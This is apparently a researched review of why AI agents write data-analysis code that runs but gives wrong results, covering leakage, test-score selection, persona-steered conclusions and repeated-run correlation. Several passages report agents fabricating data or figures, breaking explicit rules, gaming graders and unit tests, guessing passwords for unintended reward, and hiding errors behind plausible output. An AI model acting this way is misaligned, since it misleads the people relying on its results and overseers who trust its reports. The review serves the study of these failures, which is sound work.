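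| Candidate chosen, by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Such contradictory scores are unusual, and a careful person might also distrust a model that does well in validation and badly on the test. But the sensible response would be to look for a bug, and The AI Scientist v2 instead chose, almost half of the time, the candidate that was worst at everything except the test. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how much this inflates a published score. With their 10,000 test cases, picking the highest-scoring of five equally good models with 80% accuracy would add only about half a percentage point, compared with almost five points with 100 test cases.

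### What the logs reveal

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could spot these four faults. For each one, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each project had the fault, with and without the logs and code.

| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
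| Poor choice of test data | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did no better than chance. This makes sense for selection by test score, because a paper that presents one experiment looks the same whether that experiment was the only one run or the one with the best test score out of many. The result for leakage is less certain, because the systems hadn't produced any, so the team had to insert it into the code and logs by hand.

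The 74% result would also look worse outside the experiment. Given logs and code, the model caught 78.3% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would be faulty.

### When analysts disagree and nobody is wrong

Some questions have several defensible answers. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market and asked whether daily trading volume had changed over time. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it rose by about 6% a year, while sixty counted shares and found that it fell by about 5%. Both answers are correct because the share price rose. Another question defined the cost of trading precisely, and all 150 agents found that it fell.

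Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, calculate that the choice between measuring volume in dollars or in shares explains 95% of the variation in the volume results. Agents that made the same choice got almost the same number. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread about as wide as before. After seeing the five top-rated reports, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

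Agreement among agents would not have been strong evidence either. When Gao and Xiao gave the question to 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, 34 measured volume by counting shares. Someone using only those agents would have seen almost all of them find that volume fell, and might never have learned that the question was ambiguous.

Counting shares becomes an error if the agent then reports that investors traded less money. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tried to separate errors from defensible choices on a larger scale, using 4,946 analyses by four models from 2025. A model auditing the analyses rejected a third of them for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. The rest still disagreed, and on one question about television news and political views, they differed even on the direction of the effect. So errors explain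 at most part of the disagreement, although the auditor probably missed some errors.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao have one agent list the possible choices in a published study and another grade them as valid, questionable or invalid. The grading happens before anyone has seen a result, so the grader can't favour choices that give a welcome answer. When they applied the method to ten studies from a management journal, the grader rejected the original researchers' main choice in three. One of those three had analysed only a subgroup selected by something that happened after the treatment. This may be a real error, because selecting a subgroup that way can create a difference that the treatment didn't cause. Elsewhere, a conclusion often depended on choices that the grader accepted, and Gao and Xiao warn against treating any of the grades as a verdict.

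The spread in results also lets a user steer an agent towards a preferred conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing political personas explored different analyses and tended to report those that suited their persona. This effect may already be fading. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part of that work with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its persona.

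Asking an agent for a particular result can change its conclusion without changing the analysis. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, whether immigration reduces support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, the agent concluded that it does in 10% of runs. When the prompt told it to look for supporting results, it reached that conclusion in 90%, although the estimates were essentially the same. The agent had left out its rule for deciding when the evidence supports the hypothesis, rather than loosening it.

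## Why language models write code that runs but is wrong

Researchers and programmers have offered five explanations for silent errors: flawed examples in the training data, facts missing from the prompt, repair loops that fix only crashes, training that rewards the wrong thing, and a tendency to answer when the model should stop. Several of these can contribute to the same error. Controlled experiments support missing facts and the tendency to answer as causes. The evidence on repair loops comes mostly from individual cases, and the evidence on rewards is suggestive. The training-data explanation is plausible but mostly untested.

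### Common patterns in the training data

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection that includes programming tutorials and public notebooks. If most notebooks scale their data before splitting it, code in that order is the most likely continuation of a half-written script. Models can also produce the majority pattern more often than it appears in their training data. If 60% of notebooks use the wrong order, a model that reproduces that proportion makes the mistake 60% of the time, but a model that always picks the most likely continuation makes it every time.

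Language models have many flawed examples to learn from. Yang and colleagues, who built the leakage checker described earlier, found widespread leakage in public notebooks. In biology, Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* that many errors in agents' work are ones the field has long made. For instance, researchers sometimes treat single cells as independent samples, although cells from the same patient resemble each other.

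It is harder to show that such examples cause models to make these mistakes. A direct test would train one model on flawed notebooks and another on corrected copies. The existing evidence is indirect. In the Next Steps survey benchmark, models did much better on familiar variables than on those specific to the survey. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) includes classic programming puzzles changed so that the textbook answer is wrong. In one, the task is to find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list, counting only stretches of even length. For the list 3, 4, 5, the textbook program runs without an error and returns 12, but the right answer is 9.

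The agents' submissions in *ML2B* contained little detectable leakage, which counts against the idea that models simply copy what notebooks do. However, the benchmark's format may explain this result. Developers also train models further after the text-prediction stage, which may remove some common mistakes.

### Facts missing from the prompt

A column name rarely shows when the values were recorded or what a blank means. The evidence that this missing context causes errors is strong, because experimenters can keep the model the same and change only the information it receives. In the tests on company and survey data, access to documents and detailed instructions each made the same model much more accurate.

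An agent that lacks a fact could ask for it instead of writing wrong code. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) withheld facts that programming tasks depended on and found that agents often did the work anyway and got it wrong. Some left placeholders or made up values. In one trial, an agent created all eight files the experimenters had removed and carried on. Others searched the rest of the project for the fact, which is harmless, or reported that they couldn't proceed.

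Trying again doesn't help when an agent lacks the information it needs. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on online data services, some of which return an empty result when they don't recognise a search term. Agents looking for one category tried "information security", "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but got no results. The accepted term was "it", which a list of valid terms would have shown them. Of 94 runs that ended with an empty result, 11 had tried a different term, and none of those 11 recovered any data.

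Sometimes a model can find the answer in the data, as when GPT-6.1 Sol used billing records to work out who was a member of the food delivery scheme. But it can't determine from the data that an income column is weekly if nothing else in the table depends on it.

### Repair that stops at the first clean run

Error messages help an agent to fix crashes. They may do nothing about a wrong assumption, and a repair can also introduce one.

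Suppose the subscription company asks an agent to estimate each customer's risk of cancelling. Last year's table has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 cancelled. It also has a column for the rating that customers give after a support call. Four hundred customers rang and left a rating, and 70 of them cancelled. The other 600 never rang, so their cell is blank, and 30 of them cancelled. The repair might go like this:

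1. The agent fits a logistic regression to the monthly fee and the support rating.
2. The scikit-learn library raises an exception, because its logistic regression does not accept blanks. The error message suggests switching to a model that does, filling in the blanks or dropping the rows.
3. The agent drops every row without a rating and runs the script again.
4. The script finishes, and the agent reports the result.

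```
# crashes: 600 ratings are blank
X = customers[["monthly_fee", "support_rating"]]
model = LogisticRegression().fit(X, customers["cancelled"])

# wrong: runs, but on 400 of the 1,000 customers
customers = customers.dropna(subset=["support_rating"])
X = customers[["monthly_fee", "support_rating"]]
model = LogisticRegression().fit(X, customers["cancelled"])

# right: keeps everybody and records who rang
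customers["rang"] = customers["support_rating"].notna()
customers["support_rating"] = customers["support_rating"].fillna(0)
X = customers[["monthly_fee", "rang", "support_rating"]]
model = LogisticRegression().fit(X, customers["cancelled"])
```

The retry changed which customers the model describes, although it looks like a technical fix. Of the customers who rang support, 17.5% cancelled, so the model's average predicted risk is now 17.5% instead of 10%. The training data includes none of the customers who never rang, whose risk is only 5%.

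The other suggestions in the error message would also have stopped the exception. Filling the blanks with the average rating would treat 600 people who never rang as moderately satisfied callers. Switching to another type of model would keep all the rows but wouldn't give the company a coefficient for the monthly fee, which it may have wanted. A clean run doesn't show which of these repairs is right. A careful agent might first find out why the cells are blank, but the loop doesn't require this.

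Ang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider automated repair useful for fixing a malformed command, a missing software package or a wrong file path, but scientifically consequential when a retry changes a quality threshold, the groups being compared or the quantity the study set out to estimate. They also warn that readers can't see what changed between attempts if only the final run is kept. Their review doesn't measure how often retries make such changes.

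The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from software testing. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compared tests that a DeepSeek model wrote on its own with tests it wrote inside three agents that could run code. These tests replace parts of a program with stand-ins that return prepared answers, then check the outcome with lines called assertions. When the model worked alone, faulty prepared answers made up about 70% of the errors in tests that ran. In the agents' tests, assertion errors made up 67% in Java and 82% in Python, and the most common fault was a missing assertion. A wrong prepared answer will often make a test fail, but a test with a missing assertion passes. Feedback from running the code therefore seems to have removed mistakes that make tests fail and left those that don't. These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't show that agents made more undetected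 mistakes in total.

Reports on data analysis are consistent with this. *DSAEval* found that agents often responded to a runtime error with a local edit that didn't address its cause. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that agents build all their later work on the mistakes they don't notice. In the example above, the retry overwrote the customer table, so every later chart and total in that session would leave out the same 600 people.

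### Hidden exceptions and invented data

Code can also avoid a crash by replacing a missing value with a made-up one:

```
# wrong: a customer with no recorded fee counts as paying nothing
fee = fees.get(customer, 0)

# right: stops if a customer has no recorded fee
fee = fees[customer]
```

If 1,000 customers pay £20 each and 50 of the fees are missing from the data, the first version reports an average fee of £19 because it counts the missing fees as zero, even though those customers paid. Zero is sometimes the right default, for example when counting calls by a customer who made none.

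Programmers often complain that language models write code that hides errors. Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher, wrote that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions" and blamed their training. A forum post, *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing*, gives the example of a function that returns 0 whenever its database query fails. The function logs a warning, but the rest of the program receives an ordinary 0. These are impressions from practice and don't establish how common the habit is.

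Sometimes agents replace a whole dataset. *GenoMAS* (2025), which describes an agent system for genetic data, reports that the agent once couldn't read which patients had hardened arteries, so it picked 40% of the samples at random and labelled them as cases. Any link between a gene and the disease in that table would be due to chance, but the table passed an automatic check because it contained a reasonable mix of cases and controls. The agent made up data in only two cohorts, and both times it mentioned the synthetic data in its notes.

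*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives an example from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier trials. The MiniMax-M3 agent needed average weights from a trial whose tables were images. The tool that fetched the page reported that it couldn't read the numbers and wouldn't make them up. The agent then wrote a script that reconstructed the weights from assumed starting values, and reported effects with confidence intervals and p-values as if the weights were measured data. This kind of failure was rare.

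In physics, *PRBench* (2026) traces some invented results to failed attempts to fix code. An agent would write a plausible simulation, run into errors or slow code, and then generate the required files from a formula with fixed numbers, although the instructions prohibited this. The study suggests that agents lose track of such rules over a long task. *BankerToolBench* (2026) describes an agent that noted the risk of inventing figures for a drug, searched for the real ones without finding them, and then invented them because the user had asked for a complete table.

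The way an error reaches an agent can greatly affect whether it fabricates a result. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), small Qwen3 models had to produce a result from a data service that refused access. With the ordinary software, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote a made-up result file in a third of its runs and the 32-billion-parameter model in half. With an added layer that delivered the error clearly, they reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no result file. Each rate is based on only six tasks, so the exact values are uncertain, but the fix took little effort and required no change to the models.

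### Rewards during training

After the prediction stage, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the grader often runs unit tests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes one such system, in which the developer's own models also write many of the tests. When proposed tests disagree, the system keeps those that the majority supports. This filters out random mistakes, but it could miss a misconception that most of the proposed tests share. A model can then earn full reward for code that contains the same misconception, such as a common but incorrect way of handling a missing value.

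Laboratory evidence shows that training can teach a model to follow its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reversed the two. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise:

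| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for coding style, including the use of defensive code, which guards against unlikely failures. So if graders favour code that never crashes, further training could plausibly make models hide exceptions more often, a habit programmers complain about. The experiment doesn't show that real graders have this preference, and o3 is now an old model.

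Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some tasks in a real training run showed a login screen but supplied no password, and the model could earn unintended reward by guessing one. In separate tests with a login screen, every Claude model tried to log in by guessing every time. Anthropic then reviewed its computer-use tasks, found that about half rewarded such workarounds or made them possible, and removed those tasks from future runs.

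Rewarded cheating on coding tasks was much rarer. Anthropic measured it in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's training attempts on one large group of tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. These rates are weak evidence of how common silent methodological errors are. A model that makes an honest but false assumption isn't cheating, so if its script passes the tests, it gets the reward and the detector doesn't flag it.

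### The missing column

The best-known test of whether newer models hide more errors is small. Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds credit-risk models, described it in a guest article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026 (summarised in hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse*, 2026). Twiss gave several versions of ChatGPT a script that added 1 to a column called `index_value`, along with the error message showing that the column didn't exist. He asked for corrected code without commentary, but no change to the code could supply the missing data.

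Twiss ran ten trials per model. GPT-4 pointed out the missing column or added a check for it in nine trials and repeated the original code in the other. GPT-4.1 printed the table's actual column names in nine, so that the user could look for the problem. GPT-5 used the row index instead in all ten:

```
# crashes: the table has no such column
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1

# GPT-5's repair: runs, and numbers the rows
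df["new_column"] = df.index + 1
```

Twiss also tried Claude models and saw a similar trend, with newer ones more likely to cover up the problem. Twiss attributes the trend to developers training on the reactions of users, including inexperienced ones who accept any code that runs. The test can't confirm this guess about how companies train their models.

The main weakness of these trials is that they all used one task, and an odd one. Every table in the pandas library has a row index, so a reader could reasonably take `index_value` to mean the row index. The prompt also asked for code without commentary, which ruled out the most useful reply. Three of GPT-4's good answers broke that instruction, and a newer model that follows instructions more closely would lose marks for obeying it. The small number of trials matters less, because if GPT-5 made this substitution less than 74% of the time,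 it would do so in ten out of ten trials less than one time in twenty.

Other tests don't support a steady decline. In an August 2026 test in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* that withheld every necessary fact, an agent running on Claude Opus reported the missing file in all 8 trials, and one running on Claude Fable did so in 6 of 8. One running on the smaller Claude Haiku invented the file in 3 of 8. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered unit tests to contradict the written instructions and counted how often models passed them anyway. More capable models generally passed more often, but the newer Claude models passed less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5, which did worst in Twiss's test, is several generations old by December 2026.

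### Answering when the right response is to stop

Twiss's task had no valid solution. Dasu and colleagues tested 17 freely downloadable models on 270 similarly impossible requests. One prompt asks for a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory however many items there are. Others ask for software packages that don't exist. The models wrote unfounded code in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. Two-thirds of the unfounded answers had no caveat, and 43% were code that compiles and runs, whose only false claims were in the comments or explanation.

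The models wrongly refused only 1 of the 1,547 requests they could have fulfilled, so developers may have room to make them more cautious. Larger models were much better at recognising theoretically impossible requests. The smallest wrote unfounded code for 84% of them and the largest for 32%. For requests involving plausible but non-existent packages and features, the rates were 88% and 61%. Size therefore helped less with facts that a model can't derive by reasoning, and the meaning of a column in a private table is another such fact.

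The wording of the request also matters. Presenting a task as routine work instead of a question raised the rate of unfounded code by 21 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues found that explicit permission to stop can help. When they told agents to flag a faulty task for a human, the share of impossible tasks that GPT-5 passed fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

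Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) ran the most careful experiment on giving agents permission to stop, in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. An API lets one program request data from another. Some APIs ignore part of a request and return a believable answer to a different question. Dip and colleagues found at least one such fault in 11 of 15 public research APIs, then had agents count records in a test catalogue whose API had similar faults.

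They detected most of these faults with simple arithmetic. Suppose a catalogue has 150 human samples, and an agent asks how many of them are blood. If the API ignores the word "blood", it returns 150. Asked for human samples that are not blood, it ignores that condition too and again returns 150. The two answers add up to 300, which is impossible with 150 human samples. Dip and colleagues used this check to warn the agent that its count was unreliable, and in some runs the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined". These are the shares of wrong answers when the API was faulty:

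| Model | No warning | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven open models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% |

The open models had detected the warning. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on sound data to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the problem, but they still gave the number until the prompt offered an alternative. Dip and colleagues link this to earlier work arguing that models guess because training and scoring reward it. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong or blank one, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

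Permission mostly led the models to give no number instead of a wrong one. The open models said they couldn't determine the count in 76.8% of these runs and gave the right count in only 5.0%. Individual open models varied widely, still giving wrong answers in anywhere from 0% to 59% of runs. Caution lowered the three GPT-5.6 models' accuracy when the API worked properly, from 92.1% with no warning system to 78.7%.

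The result applies only partly to modelling code, because the warning relied on proof that the count couldn't be right. A general instruction to be cautious, which allowed the same answer but lacked that proof, left 73.3% of answers wrong. Modelling code seldom has such a check. If an agent includes the number of injections in a survival model, or splits two scans of one patient between training and test sets, no total comes out wrong, so there is usually nothing to trigger a warning.

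Stopping is also often the wrong response to a modelling problem. In the catalogue example, the API did not provide the true count, and an agent that said so was right. But "cannot be determined" would be a mistake for the 600 blank support ratings, because the agent can answer the company's question from the table once it knows that a blank means the customer never rang.

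## Why these errors are harder to notice than crashes

The support-rating script failed twice, and the agent fixed only the less harmful failure. The crash on 600 blank cells misled nobody because it produced no result. Dropping those customers produced an average risk of 17.5% where the true figure was 10%. Anyone repairing code needs four things, and only the crash supplies them:

| What the repair needs | Crash on blank ratings | Dropped customers |
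|---|---|---|
| A signal | An exception | None |
| A location | The line that fits the model | Any line that touched the data |
| A time | The moment that line ran | Whenever somebody doubts the figure |
| A test of success | The exception is gone | The figure changes, perhaps to the right one |

The line where a program halts is a place to start looking, although the mistake may be elsewhere, since a blank cell can come from a faulty join much earlier. The time of the crash also narrows the search. If a script ran on Monday and crashes on Tuesday, the cause is probably something that changed in between. But when a manager first doubts a March figure in June, the mistake may have been there from the start.

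Counting finished jobs doesn't help either, since 405 of the 580 failed runs in the DS-STAR audit looked normal.

The test of success is the hardest of the four to replace. After changing the code, the analyst has two numbers and needs another way to choose between them. In the support-rating script, the analyst can check the average predicted risk, which should be close to the share of customers who cancelled, but there is no known value to compare with the model's coefficient for the monthly fee.

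### No answer to compare with

Software testers call a source of known right answers an *oracle*. A program that sorts a list has an easy one, because anybody can see whether the output is in order. People usually run a data analysis because they don't know the answer, so they often have no oracle. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of the research on this subject, calls this the oracle problem and lists the substitutes that scientists use. Each covers only part of the gap:

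- A second program that does the same job can expose a slip in the first, but not an assumption that both programs make.
- Simplified data, such as ten invented customers with a result worked out by hand, tests only the complications that somebody thought to include.
- An exact mathematical solution may exist for a special case but not for the real data.
- Measurements can settle a prediction, but only later. The subscription company will know at the end of March who cancelled in March.
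- Professional judgement catches an average temperature of 2,511 degrees. It is much less likely to catch a cancellation risk of 17.5%.

Errors in effect estimates are harder to notice than errors in predictions, which can be checked against what later happens. The true hazard ratio for starting vision, for example, will never be observed, so an error in its estimate can last until somebody repeats the analysis differently.

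### Errors that look like success

Leakage also removes a reason to check the code, because it tends to raise scores. An analyst who expects an AUC of 0.75 will search for a mistake if the result is 0.60, but is more likely to write up the result if it is 0.80. If analysts investigate only disappointing scores, they will gradually remove the errors that lower scores and keep those that raise them.

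A feature that leaks the outcome, such as "days since cancellation", might produce a near-perfect score, which can still arouse suspicion. But most of the leaks Roth measured raised the AUC by less than 0.1, about what an analyst might hope to gain from a good new feature.

An agent that keeps every change that raises its score and reverts those that lower it has the same bias in a stricter form. It will accept a leaky feature because the score goes up. If it later removes the leak, the score falls, so it undoes the repair.

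### Why repeated runs give false comfort

Running the analysis again seems a natural substitute for an oracle. Suppose an agent gets a question wrong with probability 0.2. If three runs err independently, the probability that all three are wrong is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If one cause, such as a misleading column name, determines whether all three runs fail, they are all wrong 20% of the time. The second and third runs then use more compute without adding information.

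Most real cases lie between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both error rates at 0.2, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers always agree, so the formula also gives the share of agreements that are wrong:

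| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 freely downloadable models judge whether statements were true and measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between their answers. That is enough to double the rate of joint errors in this example.

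Runs that share a wrong assumption can produce the same wrong number, as when six runs in the eye study all arrived at the same wrong count of eyes. Such agreement looks even more convincing when the answers are numerical, because two independent mistakes would rarely match to four digits.

Switching to another company's model may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the activity another way. That share depended as much on the models' individual error rates as on the correlation.

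Better models may also make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, and multiple-choice questions limit the possible wrong answers, so models are more likely to agree on one than in open-ended analysis.

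In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then had groups of programs vote on each output. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

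Programs written separately can fail on the same inputs, whether people or coding agents write them. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Forty-eight programs passed a 200-case entry test and then ran on a million more cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of these cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

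Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Of all the possible groups of three, 68% had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been below one case in the million, so the calculation that assumes independence underestimated failures by a factor of more than a hundred.

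### Fifty software repairs, five times each

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often an agent makes a mistake on every attempt. The study tested software repair, not data analysis, using 50 bug reports from five Python projects, including the scikit-learn library and software for astronomers. Four models each tried to repair every bug five times, starting afresh each time, and the projects' own tests showed whether each patch (a set of edits to the code) worked.

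Mehta calls a task a silent semantic failure when the agent submits a patch in all five runs and none of the five works:

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks with five wrong patches | Share of failed runs from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 | 68% |
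| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 | 80% |

Ranking the models by how often they submitted a patch would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs than GPT-5. Gemini's failures were easier to notice because it often ran out of steps and submitted nothing. For most tasks, either all five runs of a model succeeded or all five failed, so a second run usually had the same outcome as the first.

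In one bug, a table silently converted a certain kind of column to another type. The correct fix was to delete the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead added a warning that the behaviour would change in future. GPT-5 misread the bug report in the same way and also failed five times.

Across runs, the wrong patches for such a task probably shared an approach more than they shared code, and the measurements don't fully support Mehta's description of them as nearly identical. On a scale from 0 to 1, their text overlapped by 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for patches from unrelated tasks. Part of that difference would exist even without a shared mistake, because two patches for the same bug often edit the same lines. On a measure of similar meaning, the wrong patches scored 0.80 to 0.91 and unrelated ones about 0.5.

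Different models also failed on the same tasks. The reported overlap implies that 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent failures were also among Llama 4's 33. Chance would produce about 12 or 13, because Llama 4 failed silently on two-thirds of the tasks. On 8 of the 50 tasks, no model succeeded in any run. But 16 tasks produced a silent failure in only one model, so a second model would sometimes have exposed the problem.

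Two changes to the prompt made almost no difference to the share of bugs fixed. Asking the agent to explain the bug and its plan before editing left Claude at 65% and moved GPT-5 from 44% to 46%. Asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first left it at 44%. The second prompt reduced GPT-5's silent failures from 19 tasks to 16, but its repairs may not have improved, because about six of the 250 runs now ended without a patch and a single missing patch removes a task from the silent-failure count.

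In a further test on ten of the tasks, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to change nothing. Every model edited the correct code in at least 60% of its runs. GPT-5 did so least often, submitting an empty patch in 40% of its runs.

Using tests to select the best of three attempts raised Claude's success rate from 65% to 74% and GPT-5's from 44% to 58%. An analyst without such tests can also generate three attempts but can't tell which one to keep.

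All four models are much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026, so the failure rates are probably out of date. It is also uncertain how often mistakes in data analyses repeat in this way. The clearest case so far is the coffee-chain task, where a much newer model gave the same wrong count in all 12 runs.

### Why AI analysts can also disagree

AI analysts made these mistakes repeatedly, but in other experiments they reached different conclusions from the same data, mostly because the experimenters held different things fixed. Mehta kept the model, prompt and task the same across five runs, and each task had one intended repair. Bertran and colleagues varied the model and the persona in the prompt, from a sceptic to someone eager to confirm the hypothesis, and their questions left the choice of method open. Support for the hypothesis rose as the persona became more eager to confirm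 it, in all three datasets and with all four models.

What agreement or disagreement between runs shows therefore depends on the set-up. Five matching runs of one agent show that the model interprets the task consistently with that prompt, but they give little evidence that the interpretation is right. If the answers change when somebody rewords the question or switches models, the change reveals a choice that a single set-up would have hidden, though the choice may be between two defensible methods rather than an error.

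However, rerunning the analysis with a different set-up can't supply a missing fact, such as whether an income column is weekly or yearly. The codebook is more useful for that.

### Who finds silent failures, and how late

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records silent failures in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which used language models to summarise information. Over eight weeks, 22 incidents occurred while the automatic indicators looked healthy. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, but people found about 70% of the failures by reading the output. They noticed, for instance, that a digest looked shallow or that a message hadn't arrived. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

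Some tests passed because they were based on the same wrong assumption as the code. One component looked for a file in three places, but the working system kept it in a fourth. The tests used the expected layout, so they passed while the component ran without its filter for five days. In the 60-day case, the operating system was blocking a backup. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and their empty output made it look as if nothing was wrong.

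A language model can also turn an error message into a finding. In one incident, a bug put messages reading "HTTP Error 400" into the notes that a model was meant to summarise. The model wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine report. An ordinary program would probably have passed on the error text, which a reader could have recognised.

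Wu also found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents in advance. For 13 of them, checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the forms or routes by which the incident could happen again. Most of the misses involved a kind of failure nobody had thought to check for.

The 70% comes from one system with one unusually attentive operator, and Wu classified the incidents with the help of the AI assistant that co-developed the system. Failures that tests caught immediately were never recorded, which lowers the share of failures attributed to tests. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are also missing, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may exceed 60 days. Most incidents were faults in running a service rather than in analysing data, but they show how long a wrong output can go unnoticed when every automatic check passes.

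### What people inspect and what they miss

How people check an analysis matters if they are the main way these errors get caught. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 employees of a software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early tool that wrote and ran code. The participants could see the code, a written explanation, and the data before, during and after the analysis. In 41 of 52 checks, they began with what the AI had done. They usually turned to the data after becoming suspicious.

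That order is risky when the explanation is wrong. One task asked how many items bought in November were returned, and the AI counted units when it should have counted distinct products. A participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, saw that the result matched, and accepted it. The expectation contained the same mistake as the result, so comparing them couldn't expose it. Another participant at first distrusted a table of flights, then gained confidence in the wrong answer after reading the explanation and code.

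Participants found other mistakes by looking at the data. For example, they browsed the brand column and saw that the AI's search for "Nivea" had missed products listed under "Nivea Men". They also tended to notice errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions, such as what it took a column called "2021" to mean. Even so, the published counts imply that participants noticed no problem in at least 5 of the 39 checks with an error. The tasks involved filtering, joining and counting. Leakage or a badly specified model would probably be harder to find by browsing a table.

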